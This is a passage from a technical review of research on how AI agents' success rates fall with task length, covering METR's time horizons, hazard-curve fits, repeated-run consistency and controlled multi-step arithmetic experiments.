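That spread is about enough to explain Hamilton's results without any falling hazard. If each task has a constant hazard, and the hazards of equally long tasks are log-normally distributed with Moss's factor of 4.7 per standard deviation, the average curve's 80% horizon is about 18% of its 50% horizon. A Weibull curve has the same ratio when κ is 0.66, which is within Hamilton's range for leading models. The calculation is rough because Moss estimated the spread with a logistic formula rather than a constant hazard.

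Errors in METR's human times explain some of the spread. METR's figures for these errors suggest they could account for nearly half of the variance among tasks whose lengths researchers only estimated. Differences in difficulty and misjudged task lengths both flatten the average curve, so it matters little to the curve's shape which of them causes the spread.

When tasks differ this much in difficulty, an "80% horizon" can mean two things. Moss's "typical horizon" is the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. Moss's "marginal horizon" is the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on an average task has odds of 4 to 1. On a task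 4.7 times as hard, its odds fall to 0.85 to 1, or 46%, and on one 4.7 times as easy, they rise to 19 to 1, or 95%. Its average success rate on an equal mix of the three is 74%.

In Moss's model, the typical and marginal time horizons are the same at 50% success but differ by about an order of magnitude at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

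Moss first argued that METR computes something close to the typical horizon and therefore overstates what agents can do at 80% reliability. In the comments, Thomas Kwa and the statistician Alexander Barry, who both work with METR, replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including the hard ones, so its figure is closer to the marginal horizon. Moss accepted the correction. Barry had also built a model of this kind, and his marginal 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were many times shorter. Barry thought Moss's were so short because Moss had assumed that researchers' estimates of human time were as reliable as measured times.

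The claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long therefore doesn't hold, but the gap between typical and marginal horizons is real. An agent user who knows only how long a task takes people should use the marginal horizon, while one who also knows that the task is typical can expect better results.

### A stretch where length hardly matters

Moss assumed that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall. They fitted one curve for all 26 models and found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes but rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere.

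They then tested their method on held-out data by dividing METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Their predictions beat those of a logistic curve on all twelve accuracy scores. Most of the improvement came from models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many from the time of GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

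The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard per minute. At a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 8 minutes should complete 84% of two-minute tasks but only 7% of half-hour ones. A Weibull curve can't reproduce the flat stretch either, because its hazard must always rise, always fall or stay constant, and here the apparent hazard is close to zero for a while and then increases again.

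METR's half-hour tasks are probably no harder for agents than its five-minute ones. It is unlikely that agents almost never fail between the second and thirtieth minute of a task and then start to fail again. The result is therefore better evidence about the tasks than about what happens during a run.

### Changing the curve and correcting for noise

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard logistic curve, including the Weibull curve, a simple moving average and a logistic curve capped at 99.5% success. To compare them, he repeatedly left out one family of tasks and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with one slope for all models gave the best predictions. Much as Hamilton had found, the standard logistic and Weibull curves did about equally well, and each fit better for seven models.

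A shared slope predicts best, which suggests that the differences between models' individual slopes are mostly noise. The differences between Hamilton's values of κ are probably mostly noise too, and noise may also explain Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5. A few unexpected failures can change a slope a lot. When METR counted every short task as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio between the model's two horizons changed so much that β rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. This moved the model almost to the line in Zhao's check, although its results on tasks longer than 15 minutes had not changed.

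METR also applied its correction for errors in human times to four of the curves. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected values were calculated from METR's percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
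| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

After the correction, the four curves nearly agree, so much of their original disagreement seems to come from how they respond to noisy human times. The size of the correction is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

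In these results, changing the curve and correcting for noise together lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by at most 43%, from 12.0 to 6.8 hours. The original confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, is much wider than this range and includes all the corrected values. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of curve. However, some GPT-4-era models have horizons in the flat stretch, and for them a more flexible curve moves the estimate outside METR's interval.

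The growth trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days for models released since 2023. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). But Moss fitted four growth paths, including one that speeds up and one that levels off, and they matched the existing data equally well, so the past trend doesn't establish how growth will continue.

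The 80% horizons are less certain. Fitting a different curve can double them, and changing how the analysis accounts for differences between tasks can raise or lower them by much more.

The data hardly constrain estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the 99% horizon is 51 seconds with a constant hazard, 38 seconds with METR's logistic curve and 3 seconds with a Weibull curve at κ = 0.6. Ord reports a twentyfold gap between the Weibull and logistic curves at this level, and slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, whereas METR's set has 228.

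## What repeated runs of the same task show

An agent that fails a task once may have been unlucky or may be unable to do it. Running the task again helps to tell which. If failures are slips that are equally likely on every task of a given length, the result will often change from run to run. If the task contains a step the agent can't do, every run will fail.

A common summary of repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers. If runs are independent and the agent's success rate on a task is p, pass^k for that task is p to the power k. A benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks.

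Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs overall. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, pass^2, the probability that two runs of the same task both succeed, is 25%. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass^2 is 50%. For eight runs (pass^8), the figures are 0.4% and 50%. The difference between pass^2 and the square of the average success rate equals the variance of the success rate between tasks, so it measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for that agent.

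Repeated failure doesn't prove that a step is impossible. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time, so a set of eight attempts will almost always contain no successes. Researchers therefore need to compare how often runs agree with how often they would agree if every step carried the same small risk of failure.

### How often runs agree

Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%, which is high because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model. Eight independent runs with a 99% success rate all succeed 92% of the time, while eight runs with a 50% success rate all have the same result less than 1% of the time.

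Nguyen and Fithian point out that a model's general ability and a task's general difficulty don't fully determine how well the model does on the task. One model may know an obscure file format that an equally able model doesn't. Their statistical model therefore gives each pair of model and task its own success rate, which is the same for every run of that pair.

The split is even clearer in a study of software repair. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent, which used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Another 24 tasks had one or seven successes, and only 21 had between two and six.

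A uniform risk of failure per step can't produce this pattern. The runs averaged 61 steps, so a success rate of 68% would imply a per-step success rate of about 99.4%. At that rate, the agent would still succeed 53% of the time on a task that took all 100 steps allowed. It would fail eight such runs in a row only 0.2% of the time, so even if all 150 tasks were that long, fewer than one would go unsolved on average.

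The 28 unsolved tasks must be hard for this agent in some other way, but the final results don't show how. The agent may have lacked a skill, missed one decisive idea or needed more than the 100 steps allowed (8% of all runs hit this limit). A perfect record doesn't mean the agent will always solve a task, since an agent with a 90% success rate succeeds in all eight runs 43% of the time. When Shen and colleagues later restarted failed runs partway through, they used only the 21 mixed tasks, which the agent had solved in some runs and failed in others.

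### Trying failed GAIA questions again

Retries on GAIA also recover fewer failures than would be expected from chance alone. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with the same Qwen model on the 165 public questions and reported pass@k, the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of k runs.

| Attempts per question | Solved at least once | Expected if all questions were equally hard |
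|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 49.7% | 77% |
| 6 | about 56% | 95% |

The second and third attempts added 18 questions, and the next three added about 10. More than 70 questions remained unsolved after six attempts.

Kansal and colleagues also tried to correct the failures. After a wrong answer, the agent reviewed its own trajectory, wrote at most 24 short examples of better behaviour and used them to train a small add-on to the model's weights. It then tried the question again with the add-on and, if that failed, once more without it. This raised the score from 38.8% to 55.8%, with an average of 2.1 runs per question.

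The repaired agent therefore did about as well as six plain attempts, with roughly a third as many runs. This suggests that the lessons mostly helped the agent do what it could already do occasionally, rather than giving it new abilities. Lessons from easier GAIA questions also raised success on harder ones by 10.5 percentage points, so the same habits probably cause some of the failures on both. But both methods rely on knowing which answers were wrong.

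Repeated runs also agreed on Claw-Eval, a set of office tasks with simulated email and calendars. The unrepaired agent succeeded in 64.4% of runs and solved 51.6% of tasks in all three runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved 27% of them in all three.

### What Princeton's reliability scores count

Princeton's HAL project has measured agreement between runs for more models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents based on 15 models five times on each public GAIA question. Their measure of agreement, outcome consistency, is the average over questions of

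(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A question scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

In Princeton University's results, outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84, and the most and least accurate agents both score 0.84. Consistency is more informative alongside accuracy, because the two together determine pass^2. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

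| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | pass^2 if all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% | 39% |
| Least accurate | 12.9% | 0.84 | 8% | 2% |

All three agents tend to succeed repeatedly on the same questions. But chance still affects the results, especially for GPT-5.5, which answers a question correctly in 63% of single runs but does so twice in a row only 50% of the time. On τ-bench's airline tasks, where the tools are more structured, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency of 0.83 for the same model.

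Older figures from the project use a different formula, which appears in Princeton's *Methodology* and which Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected. Under the old formula, a question scored 1 if all runs agreed and 0 otherwise, so the average was the share of questions on which all runs agreed. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* apparently uses this formula and lists values from 0.52 to 0.72 for 12 agents. One agent with 62.4% accuracy had unanimous results on 64% of questions. If all questions had been equally hard for it, five runs would have agreed on only 10%.

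Some of this agreement may come from the test settings. Where possible, Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely token every time. An agent can then repeat the same mistake in all five runs, even if it would sometimes avoid it under normal settings. Five failures are therefore weaker evidence that the agent can't do the task than they would be in Shen and colleagues' runs, which used a temperature of 0.7.

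From GAIA's Level 1 to Level 3, outcome consistency rose for some models and fell for others, so it doesn't show whether models fail longer questions by chance more often. Rabanser and colleagues think it rose for models whose accuracy was so low that they failed the hard questions every time. The models' use of resources became less predictable on harder questions, and Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on them.

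Princeton's overall reliability score is further still from a success rate. It averages three things:

- Consistency covers agreement in results, in the actions taken and in the resources used.
- Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Robustness measures how much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the question.

The reliability score doesn't include accuracy. An agent that answers 25.7% of GAIA questions correctly has a reliability score of 0.82, while the most accurate agent has 0.84. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be more consistent partly because there are more questions they fail on every run.

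### Estimating the hazard from pairs of runs

Requiring several successes in a row also shortens METR's time horizons. Merlet Echavarría (2026) estimated a four-run horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing four times out of four. On average, the ordinary horizon was 2.33 times as long as the four-run horizon on METR's original tasks and 2.39 times as long on those of Time Horizon 1.1. At that ratio, an agent with a one-hour horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 25 minutes.

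Merlet Echavarría treats the difference as a gap in reliability. Zhao uses the same kind of comparison to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls within a task, which the success curve for single runs can't show.

Two runs of a task both succeed only if neither fails, so together they face twice the total hazard of one run. If the hazard is constant, a single run of a task twice as long faces the same total. If the hazard rises as the task goes on, a smaller increase in length is enough to double the total, and if it falls, a larger increase is needed. For a Weibull hazard with shape w, this gives

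P₂(t) = P₁(2^(1/w) × t)

where P₁(t) is the chance that one run succeeds on a task with human time t, and P₂(t) is the chance that two runs both succeed. The formula holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length.

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the two-run horizon is 30 minutes if the hazard is constant (w = 1), 42 minutes if it rises with w = 2, and 15 minutes if it falls with w = 0.5. For four runs, the horizon shrinks by a factor of 4^(1/w), which is 4 if the hazard is constant. Merlet Echavarría's ratios correspond to a w of about 1.6.

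Zhao applied the method to the frontier models in METR's data, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The estimates of w ranged from 2.2 to 4.1 for the five models in the original data and from 1.3 to 2.8 for the ten in Time Horizon 1.1. For Claude Opus 4.6, w was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.4. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the models become more likely to fail as they progress through a task, the opposite of what Hamilton inferred from single-run curves.

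The table shows how many frontier models had a 95% confidence interval entirely above w = 1, which would rule out a constant or falling hazard.

| Data used | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row shows a serious weakness. When Zhao left out the tasks whose lengths METR's researchers had only estimated, the newer data no longer ruled out a constant hazard for any frontier model. Zhao suggests that the mix of tasks, or errors in the human times, may be responsible, but has not identified the cause. The main analyses also found no clearly falling hazard for any model, though Zhao notes that this doesn't show that the hazard never falls.

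### Independent runs and the prefix assumption

The method requires independent runs. If METR starts several runs together and a server fault spoils all of them, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the extra agreement makes the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, separated by at least an hour.

Runs from the same batch did not agree noticeably more than runs from different batches, with an estimated extra correlation of −0.04 in the newer data and 0.01 in the original data. This check is weak, because in simulations with a true correlation of 0.1 it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time. But a small correlation would not overturn the result. To bring a frontier model's estimate down to a constant hazard, the correlation would have to be at least 0.26 in the newer data and 0.57 in the original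 data. Zhao could rule out correlations that large within batches for the newer frontier models but not for the original five, so the results for those five rest on pairs of runs from different batches.

Even independent runs are not enough to show what happens within a task. Suppose an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, and the share it never solves grows with length. Both of two runs then succeed as often as a single run does, so P₂ equals P₁, and the formula fits only if w is infinite. The method would give an infinitely steep hazard because the mix of easy and hard tasks changed with length, although no run became riskier as it went on. The method is valid only if that mix stays the same at every length, which is doubtful for METR's tasks, since Kwa and colleagues found that the longer ones tend to be messier.

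The estimate therefore still relies on the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, success falls faster with length, and w comes out higher than the true shape within a run. Zhao proved that if some model that satisfies the prefix assumption fits the final results equally well, no analysis of those results alone can detect this extra difficulty, however many runs it uses.

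*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), an anonymous paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, independently reached a similar result. According to Zhao, it also uses METR's repeated runs, but estimates the distribution of task difficulty without assuming a particular form for it. The corrected shapes were again above 1. Because both papers analyse the same runs, their agreement is better evidence that the calculation is correct than that the hazard rises.

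The anonymous paper also shows that a different cause could produce the same number. If difficulty grows as a power of task length, the measured shape is the true shape within a run plus the exponent of that power. Claude Opus 4.6's value of 1.9 could therefore come from a constant hazard within each run (a shape of 1) and an exponent of 0.9. The agent would then face the same risk in every minute of a given task, but each minute of a task twice as long would be about 87% riskier.

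## Experiments that change only the number of steps

A controlled experiment can show whether an agent's risk of failure grows as it works or whether long tasks are riskier from the first minute, which the final results from METR's tasks can't show. Researchers give a model the same opening steps both as a short task and as the start of a longer one, and compare how often it gets them right.

In experiments that change only the number of steps, each step must be easy and have one correct result that a program can check. A step is one small operation, such as an addition. The researchers give the model the plan and the facts it needs, so that it can't fail for lack of either. The model works without tools.

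### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. Because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, the model only had to carry out the steps.

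"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. By the product rule, a model that gets 99% of turns right should take 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it in 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

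Accuracy on individual turns fell too. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Carrying an early mistake forward therefore does not fully explain the decline.

### Mistakes planted in the history

As a conversation gets longer, it also contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of these mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

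With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowers performance somewhat. The drop was smaller for larger models, and three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But those three also did worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

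Self-conditioning hardly affects the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after a mistake, and one mistake normally spoils a running sum. That chance depends on accuracy when the history contains no errors, which hardly fell over 100 turns for the largest models.

Unlike models that answer directly, the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Their written reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, and the setup removed the reasoning from previous turns, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. Showing the other models only the most recent turns also helped. That remedy suits this task because the latest total contains all the information needed for the next step.

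Asking a model to recheck its total every turn worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. Among leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the risk of a mistake were the same at every step, GPT-5 would make one in about 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540, a difference that would be hard to detect by testing single steps.

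### A sudden drop in accuracy

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the risk of error per step stays constant. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to replace each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained no errors.

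If the risk of failure were the same at every step, doubling the length would square the success rate. In all 19 combinations of model and task analysed, success fell faster than that. It stayed close to 100% on short problems and then fell sharply, reaching 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 symbols, depending on the model and task. Raju and Netrapalli found a similarly sharp drop on their repetitive tasks.

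Splitting the work into parts is a second way to test whether each step has a fixed risk of failure. If it did, two halves would have the same total risk as the whole, and splitting would not help. On the quantum strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50% success at about 80 symbols when the string was whole, 136 when it was split into two parts and 155 when it was split into three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it put the parts back together. Even when every part was correct, it combined two parts correctly only 82% of the time and three parts 76% of the time.

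Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions influence one another. But they scored each answer as a whole and used new problems at each length, so their curves would look the same whether mistakes became more common towards the end of a long string or a long string was harder from its first symbol.

### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao designed four experiments in November 2026 to distinguish between these possibilities. Each problem gives a starting value and two lists of numbers, a and b. At every step, the model multiplies the current value by the next number in a, then adds the next number in b. If the value is 3 and the next numbers are 2 and 1, the new value is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. Zhao's program generated the lists so that every value stays between 0 and 9, which keeps the arithmetic easy throughout.

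Each 24-step problem is the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem, with the same starting value and numbers. The model writes out every intermediate value, so a program can find its first mistake. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model tried each problem eight times at each length.

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B with reasoning got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. The model did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

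The other experiments gave the same result. The replication tested two sampling settings, which is why the table has five rows for four experiments.

| Experiment | Model and settings | Lengths compared | Loss on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7–20.1) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8–18.4) |
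| Replication | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3–17.6) |
| Breakdown by cause | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1–14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0–36.7) |

Zhao had to use longer tasks for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because it made no mistakes in the first 24 steps of 48-step trial runs. Zhao wrote down the main tests before seeing each experiment's results, but kept the plans private instead of filing them with an outside registry.

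Qwen3-8B's extra mistakes on the longer task came late in the 24 steps that both lengths shared. Under its recommended settings, it did about equally well on the first six steps at both lengths. Among runs that were still correct after step 18, it made a mistake on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the extra mistakes were spread more widely over the 48 shared steps.

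### Longer lists or more steps?

A 48-step problem has longer lists in its prompt and also requires the model to give more values. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhao gave the model the long lists in some runs but asked for only the first half of the values, which made the extra list entries unnecessary. These prompts had an added sentence telling the model where to stop. In other runs, Zhao added that sentence to prompts with the short lists to measure the sentence's own effect.

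| Change | Qwen3-8B, loss in points | gpt-oss-20b, loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Making the lists longer | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values, without the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole loss. The 1.3 points attributed to the additional steps are compatible with no effect, but an earlier comparison in the replication put the figure at 3.7 points, so a small effect is possible. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists account for about half of the loss, and asking for more values clearly hurt performance too.

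Some of that harm came from runs that gave no answer the program could read. At 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b had 69 such runs out of 800, compared with at most 17 in any other version. Zhao had decided in advance to count these as failures. If all 69 were counted as correct, the total loss would still be at least 22.8 points, but the part due to the extra values could shrink to 2.7 points.

The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far too few to strain its memory, but they may have made the model more likely to pick the wrong entry. Of 100 first mistakes on steps 19 to 24 of the long problems, 74 were consistent with the model using an entry one or two places from the correct one. But so were 11 of 14 first mistakes in the short problems, and with numbers this small such matches often occur by chance. The longer lists also led the model to write 42% more text, which could itself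 cause errors.

### Starting the second half afresh

Zhao also asked Qwen3-8B to do steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step problem, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rate in each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task, so the second half was no harder in itself. The fresh start both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

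Within the unbroken long tasks, the risk of error was much higher in the second half than in the first. In the pilot, the share of runs that were correct through step 48 was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if each problem's risk had been the same in both halves. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, the gap was 13.2 points. This comparison uses the same runs at two points, so it requires no assumption about how short tasks relate to long ones. It shows that risk rose for at least some problems, though not necessarily for most of them or at every step.

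### Why final results hide the problem

These experiments contradict the prefix assumption, which is that the first part of a long task is as hard as it would be on its own. The opening steps were the same in short and long tasks, but they were harder when more steps followed.

Final results usually can't show whether the opening steps become harder when a task is longer. Suppose that 87% of 24-step runs and 20% of 48-step runs end correctly. Perhaps 87% of the long runs were also correct at step 24, and most of them failed later. Or perhaps only 72% were correct at step 24, because the opening steps had become harder, and fewer failed afterwards. The final scores would be the same in both cases.

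Testing more lengths does not remove this ambiguity. As long as success falls with length, a single falling curve can be drawn through the final scores and read as the share of runs still correct at each step of any task, with short tasks stopping earlier. Final scores can contradict the prefix assumption only in unusual cases, such as when agents succeed more often on longer tasks than on shorter ones. To test the assumption, it is enough to build tasks that share their opening steps and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point.

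If longer tasks make their opening steps harder, ignoring this can exaggerate how fast the risk of failure rises within a run. When Zhao treated the replication data like METR's, using one length per problem and only final results, the estimated Weibull shape was 7.45. The same method applied to the steps within 48-step runs gave 4.20. The difference is in the expected direction, but its exact size is unreliable because the first kind of estimate tended to come out too high in simulations.

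### Unrelated tasks in one prompt

Longer tasks can lower accuracy even when no step depends on another. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B 24 or 48 separate sums, with every number written out, so that it had no list to search and no earlier result to carry forward. Its accuracy on the first 24 sums was 99.9% when there were only 24, and 3.6 percentage points lower when there were 48. It remains unclear whether dependence between steps makes the effect worse, because the loss was larger for the chained calculations in percentage points but smaller when measured by the change in the odds of success.

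Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found the same kind of loss with much harder tasks. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when each was asked alone, then put several of them into one prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy per question. Smaller open-weight models mostly lost more.

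The models reasoned less about each question when given more questions at once, although they had plenty of room for more reasoning. Typically, reasoning per question was roughly proportional to the number of questions raised to the power −0.54, so a question among ten got about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Every question lost a similar share, but performance fell most on those that had needed long reasoning, presumably because they had less reasoning to spare. Performance on simple factual questions hardly fell at all.

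Each model tended to fail the same questions regardless of how many were grouped together (a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for noise), but different models mostly failed different questions (0.24). Similarly, in METR's repeated runs, particular models consistently failed particular tasks. In longer jobs, models seem to put too little effort into a few demanding parts.

Reduced effort doesn't obviously explain the loss of accuracy on Zhao's chained calculations, because Qwen3-8B wrote more text per step in the longer task, 195 tokens instead of 144. On the separate sums it wrote slightly less, 48 tokens instead of 54, as Li and colleagues would expect. Accuracy may therefore fall with length for different reasons on different tasks.

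### Which part of a long task fails

A single success rate can also combine results on parts of a task that length affects differently. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning, receiving one record per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy another string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of doing the rest.

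In 20 runs, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for copying and adding stayed at about 0.4% per step, though a modest rise is possible. The risk of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Much of that rise occurred because even this controlled task became harder as it went on. The instructions for every record were the same, but later records required the model to remember more. A code can repeat after 150 or 300 steps only once the run is that long, and the model often missed such distant repeats. It missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often in the second half of the run than in the first. It also mistook new codes for old ones once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

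When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model's previously perfect count went wrong in all 20 runs and seldom became correct again. Copying and adding hardly changed. In another test, Serval changed one of the model's own counts by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the false number.

A short reminder of the correct count before every message prevented these errors. In a 200-step version with the irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder, in 19 with neutral text of the same length, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first mistake worked less reliably. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. Serval's program had the true count, but an agent doing real work would need some other reliable source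 for it.

### A million steps without an error

If long inputs and earlier mistakes make easy steps harder, removing both should make very long tasks possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

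Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call included the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026) calls this approach "atomic decomposition" and uses it as a baseline on this puzzle and another.

In this setup, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, as the simple product rule assumes. Hou and colleagues and Zhao found the opposite when one reply had to contain all the steps.

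A constant error rate would still ruin a task this long. With one error in 1,000 moves, the chance of a perfect run is practically zero. The team therefore sampled several answers for each move until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote picks it with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this probability to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle. With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives 35% and a lead of three gives 99.9%. If the model erred ten times as often, a lead of four would still give 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer puzzles need few additional votes per step.

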